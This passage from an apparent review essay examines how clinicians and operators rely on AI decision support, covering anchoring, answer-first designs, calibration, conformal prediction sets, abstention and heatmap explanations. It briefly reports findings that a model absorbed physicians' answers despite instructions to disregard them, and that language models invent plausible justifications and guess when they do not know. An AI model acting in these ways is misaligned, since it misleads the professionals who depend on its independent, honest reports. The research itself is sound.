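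The 40.0% is weak evidence of overreliance because it represents only 4 of 10 decisions, and two more right answers would have made it 60%. The clinicians also got 66.7% right without the software, slightly more than with correct support, so the study gives no sign that the software helped overall. The trainees' results suggest overreliance more strongly. They were right in 11 of 16 decisions when the suggestion was correct and in none of 4 when it was wrong, while fully trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 and 4 of 6.

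The study did not test Miller's proposal, because the software gave a verdict and underlined signs of autism but not signs against it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that highlighted evidence will protect inexperienced people from a wrong verdict shown beside it.

### Anchoring and the case for answering first

Timing matters because of anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. A pathologist who sees the system's estimate of 60% tumour cells before examining a slide may start from 60 and adjust too little. A pathologist who makes an estimate first can examine the slide without that number in mind.

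Agreement is also more informative when the professional answers before seeing the software's answer. Suppose the professional gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, the software gets it wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in only 2% of cases, so agreement is reassuring and disagreement is a good reason to look again. If the professional has already seen the software's answer, agreement may just mean that they copied it.

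Researchers often measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a related statistical model with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure.

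Rosbach and colleagues interpret this equal weighting as anchoring, but it is sensible to give equal weight to two good, independent estimates, and the AI improved accuracy overall. Their figure for harm is more informative, with wrong AI estimates overturning initially correct ones at a rate of about 7%. The study can't show how much of this harm came from the order, because it had no condition in which experts answered and then immediately saw the AI's estimate.

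The main argument against having the person answer first is that people become attached to their answers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants moved towards an AI's advice but still gave weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate. Overconfidence may both distort the first answer and make the person hold on to it.

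Physicians do revise their decisions after receiving AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions, received help from GPT-4 on each, and could then revise their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The trial used a single case and had no group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering.

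A simulation in Türkiye gives an idea of how often professionals reject good advice. In Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, 231 emergency physicians checked chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. They answered first and then saw the AI's markings, which were always correct. In 339 readings of subtle cases, the physicians initially answered that there was no pneumothorax. After seeing the AI's mark, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these readings but not in the other 128 (38%). Some physicians might have rejected the alert even if they had seen it before answering, but the study didn't test that.

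### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 entered their answers before seeing the AI's. The system could then combine the two views in a table of where they agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss it with the AI.

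Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its assessment before they made their own, and 82% when it gave it afterward. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16).

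There are two reasons to be careful about taking this result as evidence against answering first. First, the AI was considerably better than the unaided physicians at these cases, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped. The result could reverse with a less accurate system, or in the rare cases where a good system fails. Second, even with this AI, physicians who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in about 8% of cases after consulting it.

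The second reason is that the AI's second opinion was often not independent. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of the AI-first cases, but in 48% of the cases where the AI had already received the physician's answers. Those answers influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard them. The AI-second physicians may therefore have received less useful advice, in which case the trial compared the quality of the advice as well as its timing.

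Later models varied widely in how much a clinician's mistake affected them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When they added notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, the rate at which the models included that diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. Notes from an expert raised the rate by 20.4 points, partly because they contained the answer.

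Software that critiques a professional's plan would be safer if it analysed the case and stored its own answer before receiving the plan, then compared the two. Instructing a model to ignore a plan already in its input is a much weaker safeguard.

Software can also advise while the professional is still gathering information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study in which physicians had live AI assistance while questioning simulated patients. The researchers expected physicians to make better diagnoses but also to copy more wrong suggestions. A live suggestion could also change which questions the physician asks, so evidence against it may never be recorded.

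### Cognitive forcing and its price

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision to make the person think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online participants. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and a comparison group had no AI.

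The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

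Forcing reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy, and its three versions did not differ significantly. On the questions the AI got wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people with no AI.

Forcing also appears to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table's figures imply that people answered about 72% of the other questions correctly when they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. If mistakes on the questions the AI gets wrong did ten times as much harm as other mistakes, forcing would be worthwhile above an error rate of about 3%. The 5-point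 loss is small enough to be noise, so these thresholds are only illustrative, but a hospital could calculate its own from a local trial.

Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from these designs. In a busy clinic, staff who resent a required answer may type anything to get past it, which causes delay without adding an independent judgement.

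Having the professional answer first can add only a short delay. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half among participants who followed the instructions. Showing advice only on request takes less time, but it can't help a professional who is too confident in a wrong answer to ask. Many physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues never asked for advice.

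### Three settings

None of these experiments took place in a working tumour board, a resuscitation room or an air-defence unit, so recommendations for those settings are informed guesses.

A tumour board is a meeting of cancer specialists who agree on a patient's treatment. They can usually study the case beforehand, and several treatments may be reasonable, so it makes sense for members to record their own plans first, while the software analyses the case without seeing those plans. The display can then set out the evidence for and against each plan. Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions like these, which are consequential, infrequent, and made by accountable people with time to explore. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes a similar system, which compares treatment pathways and identifies questions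 to resolve before treatment. Its evaluation did not compare physicians using the system with a human board. Given the sepsis results, the board might also benefit from seeing one clear recommendation after members have recorded their plans, so that they can argue with it and adapt it.

A resuscitation team can't stop to write down a plan or read a table of evidence. For steps in an agreed protocol, such as the next drug dose, a short instruction at the right moment is best, because the hospital has already decided what to do. For the cause of the collapse, the system should instead report a finding the team can check and act on, such as "Potassium dangerously high", because an instruction like "treat for high potassium" leaves out the reason. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting the user open more detail, which would suit a team with a few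 seconds now and perhaps a minute later.

An air-defence operator may have equally little time, and a missile can't be recalled. Answering first is possible at that speed, because the West Point cadets classified each aircraft within seconds, before they saw any advice. But they saw one aircraft at a time, and an operator watching dozens can't do this for every track. The console could require an independent judgement only for the few tracks that someone proposes to shoot at. For those, it should show the aircraft's course, height and signals, including anything that suggests a civilian flight, before it shows a label such as "hostile". The main danger is that operators who have already answered "hostile" may cling to that answer when the system correctly disagrees. Having to answer first might have strengthened the USS Vincennes crew's mistake.

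## How should the system show how sure it is?

An air-defence console could show "80%", the words "very likely" or an orange light beside the label "hostile". Software that examines skin lesions could list two possible diagnoses or give none. The format affects what people understand and do, but no format can make up for a wrong estimate. Designers therefore need to know where the uncertainty in a system's estimates comes from, and whether its stated probabilities are accurate, before choosing how to display them.

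### Three sources of doubt

A system may be unsure because the case itself is ambiguous. A mole may have features that are about as common in harmless moles as in melanomas, and training the software on more photographs won't separate the two. A system may also be unsure because it was trained on too few similar cases, as when one trained on adults' X-rays is given a child's. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms, which are aleatoric uncertainty for ambiguity in the data and epistemic uncertainty for gaps in what the model has learned.

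The inputs may also be wrong. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that a missing file usually stops the software, so somebody fixes it. But a value in the wrong unit can pass every check and lead to a confident output with no sign of the fault. In targeting, an outdated satellite image could do the same.

A professional should respond differently to each problem. An ambiguous mole may need a biopsy, an unfamiliar case is a reason to give the software less weight, and a suspect input needs checking at its source. A single "60%" doesn't show which response is needed. The percentage may also be far too high for an unfamiliar case. A standard classifier divides 100% among the labels it knows, even when the patient's condition isn't one of them, and sometimes gives most of it to one wrong label. A good display would therefore show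 a warning about unfamiliar cases, and the age and source of the inputs, separately from the percentage.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give a formal definition, which amounts to this for every confidence level b:

Pr(answer is correct | stated confidence = b) = b

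To measure calibration, a tester takes cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training, groups them by stated confidence, and counts the correct answers in each group. An invented system might produce these results on 1,000 cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 220 (55%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 400 | 280 (70%) | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 170 (85%) | 10 points |

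This system is overconfident at every level. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of cases at each level, is 8 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The raw percentages from neural networks are often too high. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's scores by a constant, chosen using held-out cases, before converting them to percentages. When a network is overconfident, this lowers its top percentages without changing which answer ranks first.

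Calibration alone doesn't make a system's confidence numbers useful. Suppose two systems are each right in 900 of 1,000 cases. One shows 90% every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its numbers to find the 100 errors. The other shows 99% for 800 cases, of which 792 are right, and 54% for 200 cases, of which 108 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 92 of its 100 errors are among the 200 cases marked 54%, so a professional knows which cases to check.

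A measure called the Brier score rewards this ability to separate good answers from bad ones, as well as calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Lower is better. The system that always shows 90% scores 0.090, and the other scores 0.058.

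Even a well-calibrated number can mislead when a professional disagrees with the system. Suppose the system shows 90% for its answer to a yes-or-no question, the professional working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 such cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those and the professional in 8. So a professional who has reached the opposite answer should treat the system's 90% as about 69%.

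Confidence scores did even worse than that in *AI, Take the Wheel* by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), a study of 23 experienced trivia players. Teams answered first, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87%. When people and AI disagreed, using the stated confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance. The AI teammates used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Different people had built the teammates, so their scores may not have been comparable. A hospital that buys software from several companies could have the same problem.

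People can learn to correct for a system that overstates or understates its confidence, as Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust*. But their participants learned from errors over repeated trials. A radiologist who hears months later whether a lesion was cancer, or an officer who never finds out what a strike hit, has much less to learn from.

### Percentages, frequencies, bands and colours

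The same doubt can appear on a screen in at least seven ways, each with its own weakness.

| Display | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Melanoma: 80%" | Looks precise even if nobody has checked its calibration locally |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 lesions with this score, 80 were melanoma" | Those 100 lesions may not resemble this patient's |
| Interval | "6 to 10 nurses needed on Tuesday" | Many people misread it when drawn as a band |
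| Colour | Orange light | Someone else has chosen the thresholds |
| Words | "Very likely melanoma" | Readers attach different numbers to the words |
| Prediction set | "Melanoma or harmless mole" | Doesn't show which is likelier |
| Abstention | "No prediction for this case" | Readers may take it to mean "nothing found" |

Showing a probability can help a little. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), a study partly from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 online participants to classify people from short descriptions, for example by predicting whether a student would pass a class. Participants who saw an AI's prediction did much better than those with no AI, and those who also saw its uncertainty did slightly better still (p = 0.049). A second experiment with 600 people found no significant difference between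 showing a single value and showing a range, or between two kinds of chart.

The researchers used the true answers to make sure that the uncertainty estimates were good, which nobody can do for a new patient. Showing the uncertainty mostly brought people closer to the AI's accuracy. Only 7 of the 148 participants who saw it were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the AI's prediction.

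Some evidence supports using natural frequencies to show how sure the system is. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and made them less likely to favour what they already believed. A frequency also makes clear what is being counted, while "80%" could mean the chance of cancer, the software's general accuracy or something else.

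Intervals did badly in Rollwagen and colleagues' study of 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. The staff used a prototype that forecast how much nursing care a ward would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded 95% band and a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

With or without the band, participants scored about 0.95 out of 1 at finding the days when they needed to change the staffing. The measure penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen days. But when the researchers asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, average scores fell to between 0.28 and 0.50. Many participants looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading the note.

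People could understand the band and still not know how to act on it. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling extra staff when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. On average, the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but confidence in this study was not significantly related to how well people did the tasks. The study was small, and the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the questions.

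The prototype could have turned the band into a plan, such as "schedule eight nurses and keep two on call". But its developers would then have had to decide how much worse it is to understaff a ward than to leave a nurse idle, and ward managers may want to make that judgement themselves.

### A traffic light for a language model

A colour display did better in Qazi and colleagues' later trial of their proposed remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosis worked through six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the same mixture of good and bad advice, and only one group saw signals about how far to trust it.

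That group saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. According to a summary of the trial's registration by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

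Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The general accuracy figure may have had an effect by itself, since West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested. Separating the effects would take two more groups, each shown only one of the cues.

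The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. Physicians may have rejected more of the bad advice, accepted more of the good advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those cases.

Errors were probably easier for the traffic light to detect in this trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers planted them, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, for example about a rare disease that is poorly described in the medical literature, other models may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A test with naturally occurring errors would show how often that happens.

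The trial and the nurse-scheduling study measured different things, so their results don't conflict. But a red light has a practical advantage over a shaded band. It applies to a specific recommendation, and the physician knows to check that recommendation or work out the diagnosis without it.

### Probability words

Intelligence agencies usually express uncertainty in words. The American directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, and the British government's probability yardstick both assign percentages to a fixed list of phrases.

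| US phrase | Range | UK phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

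The two scales can give different impressions of the same estimate. A 42% chance of an attack is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The British scale also has gaps, so software that converts percentages into its phrases would need a rule for values such as 22% or 78%.

Both scales address an old problem, which is that people read different odds into the same phrase. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read it thought they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

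Publishing a list of definitions does little to fix this. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American phrases on 924 people. Without a guide, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the range followed each phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up did not substantially improve the match. So if a decision-support system has calculated a probability, it should show the number, with or without a phrase. Doubt is also more easily lost as people pass a report on if the report gives only a phrase.

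ICD 203 also separates how likely an event is from how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgement, and tells analysts not to combine the two in one sentence. Software designers could copy this rule by showing "70% likely to be a missile launcher" on one line and "based on one image, nine days old" on another.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. In its simplest form it takes four steps, described by Hullman and colleagues and by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Here they are for a system that diagnoses skin lesions:

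1. Set aside some cases with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on. Suppose there are n = 99.
2. Give each case a score for how poorly the model did on it: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the accepted error rate. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1 and the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
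4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis that the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives melanoma 50%, a harmless mole 30% and every other diagnosis 12% or less, the list is "melanoma or harmless mole". If it gives melanoma 97%, the list contains only melanoma.

The method works because the new patient is another case from the same source. Among the 100 scores, the new patient's is equally likely to hold any position from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. The model's percentages needn't be calibrated, although poor ones lead to long lists.

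This reasoning requires the new case to be interchangeable with the earlier ones, a condition called exchangeability. The condition can fail when a hospital installs a new scanner or an enemy starts using decoys.

The simple version can also produce an empty list when the model is completely unsure. If the model gives each of seven diagnoses about 14%, for example, none reaches 15%. A hurried doctor could mistake the empty list for good news. More elaborate scores reduce this problem, but a display should never show an empty list without an explanation.

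### What 90% coverage leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the patient in front of the doctor. Hullman and colleagues note that medical papers have sometimes wrongly called it "personalised". Suppose a system sees 1,000 patients, 900 with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. Its lists could contain the right diagnosis for 840 of the common cases (93.3%) but only 60 of the rare ones (60%). The system would then meet its 90% guarantee, with 900 correct lists out of 1,000, while missing the diagnosis for 40 of the 100 patients with rare conditions.

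This matters most if professionals must choose from the list. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarises research by Straitouri and colleagues in which experts were more accurate under that restriction than when they could choose other answers. But in the example, the restriction would make a correct diagnosis impossible for 40 patients. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models an expert who always recognises the right answer when it is on the list. Even this expert's accuracy on each condition only equals the coverage for that condition, which here would be 60% for the rare ones.

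Developers can set a separate threshold for each group of patients, but each threshold is then based on fewer cases. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) notes that this makes the coverage more variable. For a 90% target, the true coverage of a system calibrated on 999 cases has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. With 99 cases it is about 3 points, and with 9 cases about 9 points. Coverage still averages at least 90% across many such systems, but the one a hospital uses may fall well below that. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for any number of calibration cases, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few.

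Certifying a strict limit on severe errors takes even more data. A tester who wants 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% needs 299 severe cases with no errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three medical imaging settings. Two met a 5% limit overall, but none could meet a 1% limit because there were too few severe cases to certify it, even with no errors.

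### Do prediction sets help people?

Cresswell and colleagues gave 450 online participants one of three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, naming the emotion in a comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage. In all three tasks, participants were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three answers. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three answers.

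The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and people did worse as the sets grew longer. No group saw just the model's top answer with a percentage, so the experiment doesn't show that sets are better than that simpler display. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people using the sets.

Sets of possible answers may be more useful to a specialist who can order another test. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) evaluated AI models on cancer data. When the top answer was wrong, the set still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set held three possibilities that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which pointed directly to further HER2 testing. The evaluation did not test whether doctors would act on these sets.

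A set still doesn't show how likely each entry is. "Melanoma or harmless mole" looks the same whether the model gives melanoma a probability of 80% or 20%, and Hullman and colleagues point out that the user has to find a way to choose between the entries. Printing a calibrated percentage beside each entry would fix this.

Equal coverage for different groups doesn't guarantee equal help either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that equalising coverage across groups made people's decisions more unequal, while equalising the length of the lists reduced the inequality. This is probably because a group the model handles badly needs longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are less helpful.

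### Confident prose and declining to answer

İlgen and colleagues warn that language models' fluent explanations can lead clinicians to overestimate how reliable a recommendation is. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, speaking of AI in general, that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

An accuracy score alone can hide a model's habit of guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this habit as the share of failed factual questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Two models that each fail 100 questions on the same test have the same accuracy, even if one gave 60 wrong answers and declined the rest while the other gave only 5. Buyers should ask for this rate as well as for accuracy, though a low rate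 doesn't mean that a model knows more, and rates could differ for medical or military questions.

Declining to answer also has a downside, because people react to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on 259 American clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI made a separate prediction for each condition. Some clinicians saw all three predictions, including wrong ones. For others, the AI withheld the wrong ones and showed the message "the model defers to you".

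These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or abstained:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave an unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The overall difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

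Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the AI's abstention to mean that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on screen drew their attention to the other conditions. All the clinicians in this group had first confirmed that an abstention expressed no opinion. They also had to estimate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so they can't have just forgotten the one without a prediction. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, while the rest missed 13 points more. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

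A real system would probably do worse at choosing when to abstain. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. A hospital's software would have to abstain when its confidence was low, so its confident mistakes would still appear on the screen.

The system could instead hide all its predictions for a patient whenever it withholds one. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. There, abstention did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. In a hospital, this approach would also hide some correct advice, but a doctor would no longer see "heart failure: likely" next to a blank for pneumonia.

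## Do explanations help people catch the system's mistakes?

In most experiments, explanations have not helped people notice the software's mistakes. Designers often add them because a low confidence score can warn a doctor that an answer may be wrong but doesn't show what is wrong with it. If the software shows why it suspects pneumonia, for example, the doctor is supposed to be able to spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. But explanations often make people follow the software more, whether it is right or wrong. The ones that do help are mainly those that let a person check the answer quickly.

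### Where an explanation comes from

Software can present at least five kinds of information as an explanation, and most do not record how it reached its answer.

| Explanation | Example | Relation to what the model computed |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Bright patch over the lower right lung | Calculated from the model, but shows only where it looked and not what it found |
| List of factors | "Age +12%, heart rate +8%" | Exact for simple models, approximate for neural networks |
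| Similar past cases | Three earlier X-rays and their diagnoses | The cases are real, but the model may not have used them |
| Written reasons | "Fever and a high white cell count suggest pneumonia" | A plausible account, often written after the answer |
| Link to a source | A highlighted line in the patient's notes | The source is real, but may not support the answer |

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) separates models simple enough to understand directly from those that need an explanation afterwards. A risk score that adds points for age and blood pressure can show its whole calculation by displaying those points. A deep neural network is too complex for that, so developers use a second, simpler model to approximate it. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to the input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a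 simple formula to the results. The formula may not match how the network works.

Written reasons can reflect the system's calculation even less accurately, because language models can invent justifications. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text can influence the answer, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it did.

### Heatmaps that should have given the model away

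*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice when a model relied on the wrong evidence. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They saw a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely each of three conditions was to have caused the patient's acute respiratory failure.

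The clinicians did two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw a heatmap with each prediction. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had considered these heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

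Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to or subtracted from that figure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide enough that the heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. But they did not solve the problem, since clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no AI.

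Some clinicians may not have understood what the heatmap meant. Others may have noticed that it was odd but accepted the prediction anyway, since a model can be right for a bad reason. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference matters because training in how to read heatmaps could help only the clinicians who had misunderstood them.

A study of radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, separated the effect of the heatmap from that of the verdict. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants first judged whether each image was abnormal, then judged again after seeing a heatmap. Finally they saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis of the whole examination, with its percentage confidence. These are the shares of correct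 answers:

| | No AI | After heatmap | After yes/no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was right, its yes-or-no diagnosis had a larger effect than the heatmap. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points among students and 4 among qualified staff by the end. The heatmap alone helped little, and on abnormal examinations it significantly lowered accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6% across both groups, possibly because a heatmap shows where the AI looked but not whether it found a fracture there.

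These figures are weak evidence of what would happen in a hospital's reporting room. Each participant saw only three examinations, 43% of participants used a phone, and their unaided accuracy was close to chance. The AI got only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Participants also judged single images in the earlier steps but whole examinations in the last one, which may account for part of the final rise.

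Specialists with a better model showed a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

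In the one direct comparison here, lists of factors and similar past cases did no better than performance figures alone. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw an AI's advice with a list of contributing factors, similar examples, or only figures on the model's performance. All three groups caught between 60% and 62% of the infections on average.

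### Written reasons and agreement between sources

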